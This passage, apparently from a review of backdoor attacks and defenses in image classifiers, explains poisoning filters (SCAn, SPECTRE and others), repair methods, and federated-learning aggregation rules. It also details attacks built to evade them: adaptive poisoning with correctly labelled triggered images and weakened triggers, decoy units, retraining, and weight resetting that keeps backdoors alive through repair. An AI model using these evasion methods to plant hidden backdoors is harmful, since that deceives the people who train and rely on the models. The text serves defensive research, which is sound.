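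*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019; also presented at a security conference in 2021) attacked the assumption more deliberately. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger works on any image, so the network can respond to the trigger and ignore everything else. The paper's backdoor works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds triggered images from that class with the wrong label, as in an ordinary backdoor, and "cover" images, which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The network then has to learn that the trigger changes the label only when the image also has the features of the source class. As a result, the representation of a triggered image depends on its content as well as the trigger, and lies closer to the representations of clean images.

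On the traffic signs, with 2% mislabeled images and 1% cover images, the trigger worked on 98% of images from the source class and on fewer than 5% of the others. To catch 95% of the poisoned classes, Activation Clustering also had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes, compared with none under an ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10, it had to flag 21.1% of the clean classes. Tang and colleagues write that Spectral Signatures also fails but leave out the numbers for lack of space.

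The attack changed only the training data, and Chen and colleagues' threat model explicitly includes triggers that work on a single source class. The attack therefore broke Activation Clustering on traffic signs within the defense's own threat model as early as 2019. The result on CIFAR-10 is less clear-cut.

Tang and colleagues then built a filter against their own attack. SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

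$$r=\mu_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon$$

The first part is the same for every image in a class, such as the features that identify a person's face. The second part covers variation such as pose or lighting. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. For example, a smile changes one person's face in much the same way as another's. The defender can therefore learn normal variation from all the other classes and apply it to the suspect one.

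SCAn estimates the covariance $S$ of the variation from a small set of trusted clean images. For each class, it then compares two explanations of the data. In one, all images share a single center $\mu$. In the other, there are two groups with separate centers, and image $i$ belongs to group $g(i)$. To find the groups, the algorithm starts from a random split, computes the two centers, moves each image to the side of the boundary where it fits better, and repeats until the split settles. The test statistic measures how much better the two-group explanation fits:

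$$J=\sum_i\Big[(r_i-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu)-(r_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{g(i)})\Big]$$

Two centers always fit at least slightly better than one, so SCAn flags a class only if its value is far above the median for all classes. Dividing by $S$ makes the method more sensitive than k-means, because a small gap between two groups gets a large weight if it lies in a direction where images of the same class normally vary little.

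SCAn caught 95% of the traffic-sign classes poisoned by the source-specific attack and flagged 0.15% of the clean ones. It needed a set of trusted images as small as 0.3% of the dataset, and it still worked when some of those images were poisoned.

Tang and colleagues tested their own defense against adaptive attacks, which the papers introducing the 2018 filters did not do. An attacker who knew $S$ might be able to design a trigger that evades the defense. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values and found that the estimates of $S$ differed from one another by about as much as their own size, so an attacker can't learn $S$ from a copy of the network. They also ran an automated search for a trigger that would lower the test statistic, retraining the network at every step. After 10,000 steps and a month of computing on two GPUs, the statistic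 had not fallen meaningfully. An attacker who used eight or more triggers, each for a different target class, got some of them past the defense, but detection recovered when the defender had more clean data.

The month-long search offers limited reassurance because it varied only the trigger and kept the rest of the attack fixed. The attack that later beat SCAn used different labels and weaker triggers in the training data, and it required no search.

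### SPECTRE and the problem of small amounts of poison

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different weakness of Spectral Signatures, which checks only the direction of greatest variance and so may miss poison that shows up in another direction.

Suppose the clean representations of a class have variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in a second. An attacker adds 5% poison that lies 10 units away in the second direction. By the covariance formula above, this raises the variance there by $0.05\times0.95\times100=4.75$, to 5.75. The first direction still has variance 100, so Spectral Signatures scores examples along that direction and finds nothing unusual, even though the poison is 10 standard deviations from the clean data in the second.

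SPECTRE rescales the data so that the clean images have variance 1 in every direction, which is called whitening. In the example, the first direction shrinks to variance 1 while the second stays at 5.75, and the poison stands out. The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator, an algorithm that recovers the average and covariance of most of the data even if a small fraction is corrupt. It needs far more examples than dimensions, but each class has only 5,000 images and the representations have 4,096 dimensions. SPECTRE therefore reduces the number of dimensions before running the estimator.

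For the scoring, let $\tilde h_i$ be the whitened representation of an image and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened data in the class. The score, called a quantum entropy score, is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

Every direction counts equally when $\alpha=0$, while only the direction of greatest variance counts when $\alpha$ is very large, as in Spectral Signatures. SPECTRE uses $\alpha=4$, which gives suspicious directions more weight without relying on just one. It also uses the score to help choose the number of dimensions and guess which class the attacker targeted. The filter then removes the highest-scoring images from that class, and the defender retrains.

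Hayase and colleagues also varied the trigger. In a split attack, each poisoned image contains only one of two or three colored pixels, and the attacker puts all of them in one image once the model is in use. Splitting the trigger spreads the poison over several directions in the latent space. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger in each poisoned image | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
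|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The same pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| The same pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| One of two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older filters made things worse because they removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. The clustering results are slightly unfair to Chen and colleagues, since the version tested removed a limited number of random images from the suspect group instead of the whole group. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 do not separate well in the latent space.

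The second row conflicts with the original results for Spectral Signatures, which worked with 250 poisoned images in the same dataset. The triggers and classes were different, so the filter evidently depends on the details of the attack and is weaker than reported even against an attack not adapted to it. The split triggers exploit its reliance on a single direction and require changing only the data, so Spectral Signatures was also broken within its own threat model by 2021.

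Robust whitening accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. SPECTRE removed 124 of 125 images poisoned with the same pixel. It removed none without whitening and 51 with ordinary whitening, which includes the poison in the estimate. It also caught every poisoned image in nine clean-label tests, some of which had as few as 62 such images. Hayase and colleagues did not test an attack designed against whitening.

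### An attack through the data alone

As of 2021, the best filters still beat data-only attacks. Qi and colleagues made two changes to the usual backdoor attack to test whether a data-only attacker could make the clusters overlap.

Their first change is to leave many of the triggered images correctly labeled. In the usual attack, every triggered image carries the target label, so the network can learn a response to the trigger strong enough to override everything else, and the filters detect that response. If half of the triggered images keep their true labels, a network that responds so strongly misclassifies them, so training weakens the response. Tang and colleagues had also used correctly labeled images, but there the network could learn a simple rule about the source class. Here the images that keep their labels are chosen at random, so no simple rule fits. The network has to combine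 the trigger with details of each image, and its representations of poisoned images come to resemble those of clean ones.

On its own, the first change also weakens the backdoor. The second change makes up for that by using a weaker trigger in training than in the attack. Each poisoned image contains only part of the trigger, or a faint version of it, and the part varies from image to image. Once the model is in use, the attacker applies the full trigger, which is stronger than any version the network learned to ignore. Varying the trigger in training also scatters the poisoned images in the latent space, much as the split triggers do.

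Qi and colleagues built two versions of their adaptive attack. One blends a faint picture over the whole photograph, and the other adds small patches. They compared both with six static attacks on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabeled images, which they call the payload, and the adaptive attacks also used 150 or 300 triggered images with correct labels. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

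| Attack | No filter | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as used by Gu and colleagues | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blended picture | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each image | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Input-dependent pattern | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
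| Clean-label | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific, from Tang and colleagues | 96.5% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive, blended picture | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive, patches | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

The last column is the clearest evidence in this case. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the payload in all six static attacks, but only 6.9% in the adaptive blended attack and none in the adaptive patch attack. Removing the same number of images at random from the target class would probably have caught a few of the 150 payload images, so SPECTRE may have been cleaning the wrong class.

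The comparison favored the defenses. Qi and colleagues set the expected amount of payload for the filters that needed that number, and reported each filter's better result, with or without data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images). They also ran the static attacks with 300 mislabeled images, to match the total in the adaptive blended attack, and SPECTRE still caught nearly all of them.

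SPECTRE was therefore broken within its own threat model. The attacker changed fewer than 1% of the training images and had no other access, and the amount of payload was within the range SPECTRE had handled in its own tests. The other three filters were also broken within their threat models, but the attack is weaker evidence against them because they had already failed against some of the static attacks. Five of the six static attacks kept a success rate above 60% against Activation Clustering.

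Much of that earlier failure came from the small amount of poison. With 150 images of the static blended attack, neither Activation Clustering nor SCAn removed any payload, but with 300 images they removed 85% and 95% of it, respectively. The earlier failure is therefore compatible with Tang and colleagues' report that SCAn detects this kind of attack.

The attack needed both the correctly labeled images and the weakened triggers. When the correctly labeled images were left out, SPECTRE removed two thirds of the payload, and the success rate of the blended attack fell to 9.1%. With those images but no weakening of the triggers, the success rate was only 52.1% before any filtering and 32.5% after SPECTRE. Using less poison was not enough by itself, since SPECTRE still caught 84% of the poison in a static blended attack that used only 50 images.

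### Limits of the attack

Stealth makes the attack less effective. The adaptive blended attack works on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for the static one, and its success rate falls to 56.5% when the number of correctly labeled images rises from 150 to 450. The payload also has to stay small. When Qi and colleagues raised it to 1,000 images, about 2% of the training set, the filters caught much more of it. With that many copies of the trigger, the network learns a strong response to it despite the correctly labeled images.

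Results on other data and networks are mixed. On a ten-class sample of larger photographs, SPECTRE again removed all of the payload in both static attacks and none in the adaptive ones. On the traffic signs, it also removed nothing in three of the four static attacks, so its failure against the adaptive attacks there is little evidence about the effect of adaptation. Those three included the source-specific attack, which SCAn also missed completely, even though Tang and colleagues had designed SCAn to catch it on that dataset. The likely reason is again that there was less poison, with 0.3% mislabeled images instead of 2%. With a VGG network on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures, the oldest filter, removed more than half of the payload in both adaptive attacks, while the other three filters removed none.

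The attack targets latent filters specifically, and other kinds of defense sometimes did better. One of them reconstructs the trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it. This cut the success rate of the adaptive patch attack to 2.2% but hardly affected the adaptive blended attack.

Qi and colleagues still found a difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between the two groups in the latent space. The difference was much smaller than in a static attack. A better filter might be able to find it without that knowledge, and it was still an open question whether an attacker who controls only the training data can eliminate it.

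### Detectors that claim to catch these attacks

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), the next independent test of the two newest filters, tried them on backdoors in distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that stand in for a much larger one. SCAn could not reliably identify the poisoned class. SPECTRE worked on some datasets, but on one dataset its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%, even when given the class to examine. Both filters were designed for a very different setting, so these results show how narrow their protection is more than they strengthen the case that the filters are broken.

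In 2022, some of the researchers behind the adaptive attack also proposed a detector that intervenes in training to expose the poison. Qi and colleagues mention it among several defenses that don't depend on latent separation, but they don't include it in their comparison.

Three detectors from 2025 withstand the adaptive attacks or variants of them, according to results reported by each detector's own developers.

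*TED-LaST* (2025) uses the neighborhood relations between examples instead of plain distances, and gives more weight to the most informative features. Its developers strengthened the existing adaptive attacks before testing against them, which is more than the developers of the 2018 filters did. They report precision above 90% (more than nine in ten flagged examples were malicious) and an F1 score above 85%. The F1 score combines precision with the share of malicious examples caught, so a detector scoring 85% could still miss up to about a quarter of them. That could matter in a training set, since Qi and colleagues' static blended attack succeeded 69.7% of the time with just 50 poisoned images.

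*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, an outside model trained on images and their captions, to pick out training images whose labels look doubtful. An attack that only hides poison in the victim's latent space therefore doesn't automatically defeat it. In the main experiments, the attacker knows nothing about the defense. An appendix covers an informed attacker who borrows the random masking and varying trigger strength of the adaptive blended attack. Most of the strongly triggered images still fell inside the defense's detection region, and those that fell outside it had only weak triggers.

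However, that test used a poisoning rate of 5%. The original attack used a payload of 0.3% and was becoming easier to detect at 2%. The higher rate may matter less for a detector that uses an outside model to check each image, but the test doesn't show how well the defense works against the small payloads that made the original attack hard to detect.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) addresses a related problem: detectors that inspect a trained model can mistake the normal features of a class for a backdoor, or overlook a backdoor that resembles them. The method reduces the influence of those normal features. In the paper's experiments, it performed well against the adaptive blended attack and against a variant whose trigger increasingly overlaps with the target class's features, and detection remained accurate even at a high degree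 of overlap. Detectors of this kind can identify a model that has a backdoor, but they do not remove the backdoor.

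## Case 3: Repairing a backdoored model by pruning, fine-tuning or unlearning

The filters in Case 2 need the training data, but a customer who receives a finished model may have only that model and a small set of clean examples. Repair methods try to remove the backdoor from the model without knowing the trigger. Developers usually test these methods by feeding triggered inputs to the repaired model, and many methods bring the attack success rate close to zero in this test. Two studies from 2024 found that attackers can often restore the backdoor after a repair. A third, from 2025, introduced a backdoor that still works after most repairs.

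### Fine-Pruning and the attack its authors built

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes an attacker who controls training and may even set the weights by hand. The attacker can't change the network's design or see the clean examples the customer holds out to check the trained network.

The first half of the defense is pruning, which relies on an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggered inputs activate units that stay inactive on clean ones. The defender runs clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer, then removes units, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops by about 4%.

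Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to evade pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its silent units, and trains what remains on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to use the same units as the network's ordinary behavior. Finally, the attacker puts the silent units back as decoys, and a defender who prunes the network removes these first. On a face-recognition network, pruning did not disable the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

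The second half of Fine-Pruning is fine-tuning, or further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can miss an ordinary backdoor. A unit that outputs zero on every clean example has no effect on the loss, so training leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning does work against the decoy attack, because that backdoor uses units that clean examples also activate. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first and fine-tunes afterward. The table shows attack success rates.

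| Task and trigger | No defense | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Fine-Pruning against the decoy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, a Post-it note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% | 37% |

The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because any wrong label counts as a success in that attack.

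However, Liu and colleagues designed the decoy attack against pruning, not against pruning combined with fine-tuning. They acknowledged that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor, and they had no guarantee against this.

### Distillation, fragile units and unlearning

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data, and it becomes the teacher. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same data to classify correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map $A^l$ adds up the squared activations of layer $l$ at each position in the image, so it shows where the network responds most strongly. The student minimizes

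$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert\frac{A^l_{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert A^l_{\text{teacher}}\rVert_2}-\frac{A^l_{\text{student}}}{\lVert A^l_{\text{student}}\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

Using 5% of the training data as clean examples, NAD cut the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The triggers included small patches, blended pictures, faint stripes and reflections. Li and colleagues also tested NAD against adaptive attacks. In the main experiments they set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which is hard for a defender who doesn't know the attack.

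Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), adds worst-case noise to the weights of a model's units so that the backdoor behavior appears on clean images, then prunes the units that are unusually sensitive to the noise. It needs very little clean data. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025), ANP cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 1.1% using 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

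The third method, I-BAU, comes from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021). It treats the unknown trigger as the worst pattern $\delta$ that anyone could add to all the clean images at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i\big)$$

I-BAU's inner step searches for a pattern that makes the network fail, and its outer step trains the network to give the right labels despite that pattern. The worst pattern changes as the weights change, so the outer step uses a gradient that accounts for this. The paper reports that I-BAU was the only method to work against all eleven attacks tested, and that it still worked with just 100 clean examples.

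### Retraining the repaired model

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model with a low attack success rate has lost what it learned about the trigger. They measured how easily a repaired model relearns the backdoor. If it does so from a few examples, and a clean model learns almost nothing from the same examples, part of the original backdoor must have survived.

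They planted backdoors by poisoning data, repaired the networks, and then trained each one for five more passes over 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, between one and ten of those images had the trigger and the attacker's label. The test assumes an attacker who can change the repaired model's weights. They tested ANP, I-BAU and three newer methods. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that shrinks unusually large weights, FST pushes the network's features away from their old values, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The table shows success rates averaged over four attacks, for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

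| Model | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Repaired using the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The last two rows make the result convincing because a network that never had a backdoor learns almost nothing from so few triggered images, and neither does one that the defender repaired with real triggered images and their correct labels. This comparison works only within a narrow range of image counts. For the patch trigger, Min and colleagues used five images because ten would have planted a working backdoor in a clean network too. In some cases, the backdoor mostly failed to return. With 1% poison, ANP kept the blended attack below 1% even after retraining, and on a 50-layer network repaired with I-BAU, the patch trigger recovered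 to only 18%.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models in varying proportions:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}$$

For the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate tended to climb above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model's share exceeded about 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave a model that passes the usual test but is still close to the backdoored one, so a little training brings the backdoor back.

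Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), puts this explanation to the test. At each training step, PAM moves the weights $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ back toward the backdoored model $\theta_0$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta\rVert_2}\right)$$

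Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss is computed on correctly labeled images, some clean and some with triggers that BTI reconstructed. This should keep the network working correctly both at its final position and some way back along the path. In the table's setting, PAM reduced the average success rate to 2.2%, and retraining raised it to only 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

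With a small step of $\rho = 0.1$, retraining brought the blended attack back to 33.3%, compared with 2.7% at $\rho = 0.5$. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by checking that clean accuracy stays above a threshold, which a defender can do without knowing the attack. They tested PAM against the retraining that had motivated it, so the results don't show how it would do against an attacker who planned for it. The re-evaluations by Xu and Koffas and by Zhu and colleagues, discussed below, don't include PAM.

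Min and colleagues also built an attack that leaves the repaired model unchanged. A small network learns to add a faint pattern to each input, so that the repaired model reacts to the altered input as a retrained copy reacts to the original. This raised the success rate by 66 percentage points on average. They describe the attack as working through queries alone, which is true only once the network has been built, because building it requires a retrained copy of the repaired model and therefore its weights. Patterns prepared against one repair method had an average success rate of 32.1% against others.

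### Changing the trigger instead

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, asked the same question about an attacker who can change the trigger but not the repaired model. The attacker looks for one faint pattern that, added to every triggered image, makes the backdoor work again.

They tried three levels of access. In the first, the attacker sees the repaired model's weights. In the second, the attacker can only send inputs and read the scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image. In the third, the attacker has no access to the repaired model, so it repairs copies of the backdoored model with other methods and uses those copies to design the pattern. The table shows average success rates over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, where each defense had 5% clean data.

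| Repair | Original trigger | Weights visible | Queries only | No access, own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

The last column isn't strictly comparable with the others because that version of the attack used more triggered images and a different limit on the size of the pattern.

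The first column shows that NAD performed poorly even without a new trigger. It left the blended attack with a success rate of 47.6%, compared with 4.0% in the original paper, which used a different network. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD left a "non-negligible" success rate. The query attack is unreliable. Against NAD and the blended trigger, it reached a success rate of only 14.1%, lower than the original trigger's 47.6%.

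Zhu and colleagues explain their results with a measure they call the backdoor existence coefficient. They find the units in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger, then compare how those units respond to triggered images in the backdoored model ($A$), the repaired model ($D$) and a clean model ($C$). With $S^{(l)}$ as the similarity between two models at layer $l$, averaged over $N$ layers, the coefficient is

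$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The score is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. Many repaired models scored high even though the original trigger hardly worked on them, and models with higher scores were usually easier to attack. But a high score only means that the network still responds to the trigger internally. FST, which scored especially high, resets the network's final layer, so the earlier layers can keep responding to the trigger after the link to the attacker's label is gone.

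A larger difficulty is that a faint pattern can also fool a classifier that never had a backdoor, as in an ordinary adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the version of the attack that uses the weights succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks and 93.9% on repaired ones. The version that uses only queries succeeded 57.0% and 59.9% of the time. Most of the success on this dataset therefore doesn't depend on a surviving backdoor. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where the version that uses the weights succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on repaired ones. Min and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own pattern attack and added a penalty for fooling a correctly repaired model, after which their patterns had little effect on clean networks.

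### Hiding the backdoor in the weights

In both 2024 studies, the attacker plants an existing backdoor and looks for a way around the repair afterward. Xu and Koffas considered an attacker who prepares for the repair during training. They first tested 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10, including some with nearly invisible triggers and some designed to hide in the latent representations, and each failed against at least one repair method.

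To find out why, they measured how much the output of each unit changes when the trigger is present. For unit $k$ in layer $l$, with output $f_l^{(k)}$, the trigger-activated change is

$$\text{TAC}_l^{(k)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert f_l^{(k)}(x)-f_l^{(k)}(G(x))\big\rVert_2$$

where $G(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. In backdoored networks, a few units changed far more than the rest, because training had given them large weights so that the trigger could override everything else in the image. Xu and Koffas suspect that a fainter trigger makes this worse, since the network has to amplify a smaller signal. Removing the most reactive units disabled the backdoor in all ten attacks they examined this way, while accuracy stayed high. A real defender can't use this method, because it requires the trigger, but repair methods look for the same units indirectly.

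Their attack, Grond, prevents these units from forming. The trigger is a faint pattern, at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, that already pushes images toward the target class. In this clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to training images of that class. After each pass through the data, the attacker estimates how strongly each unit can amplify changes in its input, $\sigma$, and resets the outliers in each layer:

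$$\theta_l^{(k)}\leftarrow\operatorname{mean}(\theta_l)\quad\text{if}\quad\sigma_l^{(k)}>\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_l)+3\operatorname{std}(\sigma_l)$$

The attacker in effect runs a pruning defense throughout training, and the backdoor survives because it is spread over many units. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network.

| Attack | No repair | Fine-Pruning | ANP | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
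|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 76.0% | 2.8% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive blended attack by Qi and colleagues | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Grond, 5% poison | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 80.1% |
| Grond, 0.5% poison | 92.9% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 76.9% |

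Fine-Pruning fails here against two of the oldest attacks. It also did badly in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where attacks still succeeded 67.0% of the time on average after it was applied. They suspected that the last layer of their small network had too few units for the backdoor to occupy separate ones. According to Abad and colleagues, Fine-Pruning is nevertheless the third most popular baseline in papers on backdoor defenses, so a new method can easily look good by comparison.

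I-BAU's results vary between studies. After the repair, the patch trigger's success rate was 76.0% here but only 1.6% in the tests by Min and colleagues, although both studies used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial example, so some of its success could have nothing to do with a backdoor. One comparison suggests that the trigger alone accounts for little of that success. On a newer type of network, FT-SAM cut the attack's success rate to 2.4% when the attacker left out the resetting step, but only to 92.0% when the attacker included it.

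Some repairs weaken Grond on some networks. On a DenseNet, FT-SAM reduced the attack's success rate to between 17% and 24%. On a VGG network, I-BAU reduced it to 14.5% when the attacker had designed the trigger on a different type of network, but only to 76.5% when the types matched.

Backdoors can also survive repair in other attacks where the attacker controls training, including the one by Tan and Shokri in Case 2. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a training step that makes triggered images activate the same units as ordinary images of the target class, much like the decoy attack of 2018. Across eight attacks and eight defenses, including Fine-Pruning, NAD and I-BAU, this raised average survival after repair from 39.1% to 62.5%.

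### Which of these attackers the defenses claimed to stop

Fine-Pruning and NAD assume an attacker who has no control over the model after handing it over. Retraining the repaired model is outside that threat model, so the retraining results of Min and colleagues count as a defeat by a stronger attacker. The exception is when a customer keeps training the repaired model on new data that the attacker can poison, in which case a few triggered images may be enough to restore the backdoor. But the attacker could also plant a new backdoor, which for the patch trigger would take only about twice as many images, so what remains of the old one gives the attacker a modest advantage.

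By contrast, neither threat model requires the trigger to stay the same, and the attacker has to add it to inputs anyway. An attacker who trained the model can also repair copies of it and use them to design a new trigger, without access to the customer's version. The 99.5% success rate against NAD in that setting would therefore be a break in the strict sense if it came from the backdoor. However, the comparison with clean networks covers only the other two levels of access, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the backdoor. The safer grade for NAD is "weaker than reported", since existing attacks with unchanged triggers already got past it.

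Grond fits Fine-Pruning's threat model exactly, because Liu and colleagues allowed the attacker to set the weights by hand. ANP and I-BAU also start from a finished model that someone else may have trained. Grond breaks all three defenses within their own threat models, at least on the 18-layer network. The evidence is strongest for ANP, which had kept the success rate of eight of the 12 existing attacks below 10%. Fine-Pruning had already failed against many of those attacks, so it also counts as weaker than reported. Whether Grond breaks I-BAU depends on the type of network.

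Customers who train their own models are in a better position, since an attacker who controls only the data can't reset weights during training. The adaptive blended attack from Case 2 is more worrying for them, because it needs only poisoned data and still succeeded 67.7% of the time after ANP.

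## Case 4: Robust averaging in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the current model to clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, a vector of the changes to each parameter. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round. Google uses the method for word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 defense papers.

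The server never sees the training data, so it can't run the filters from Cases 1 and 2. A malicious client can skip training and send the server any vector. Its owner therefore has more power than a data-only attacker but less than a training-control attacker, since the server and the other clients still follow the protocol. The literature calls such clients Byzantine, a term that also covers clients with faulty hardware. Most attacks in Case 4 are indiscriminate.

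Plain averaging offers no protection, because a single malicious client among $n$ can set the average to any vector $v$. If the honest updates add up to $S$, the client sends $nv-S$. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic that is harder for an attacker to shift.

### Four rules and their guarantees

In the table, $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious ones the server prepares for.

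| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Limit on malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | Just under half |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest | Just under half |
| Krum | Adopts one client's whole update, the one closest to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbors | Just under half |
| Bulyan | Uses Krum repeatedly to pick $n-2m$ updates, then for each parameter averages the $n-4m$ values nearest the median | Just under a quarter |

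Suppose four honest clients and one malicious client each send a value for a single parameter. The honest values are −1.0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, which average 0.1. The attacker sends −100 to push the parameter down, and the plain average falls to about −19.9. Trimmed mean with $m=1$ drops the −100 and the 1.2. The other three values average −0.27, which is the lowest result the attacker could get by sending any value.

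The rule removes nearly all of the damage, but the server still lowers the parameter, which the honest clients' updates alone would have raised. The attacker could have achieved the same result by sending −1.0, which an honest client also sent.

Trimmed mean always returns a result between the lowest and highest honest values. At most $m$ values are malicious, and the rule drops the $m$ highest and the $m$ lowest, so any malicious value that remains must lie within the honest range. The median has the same property. The guarantee gives less protection when the honest values are more widely spread.

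Krum works with whole updates instead of single parameters. It scores update $g_i$ by its squared distances to the set $N(i)$ of its nearest neighbors and adopts the update with the lowest score:

$$\text{Krum}=g_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2$$

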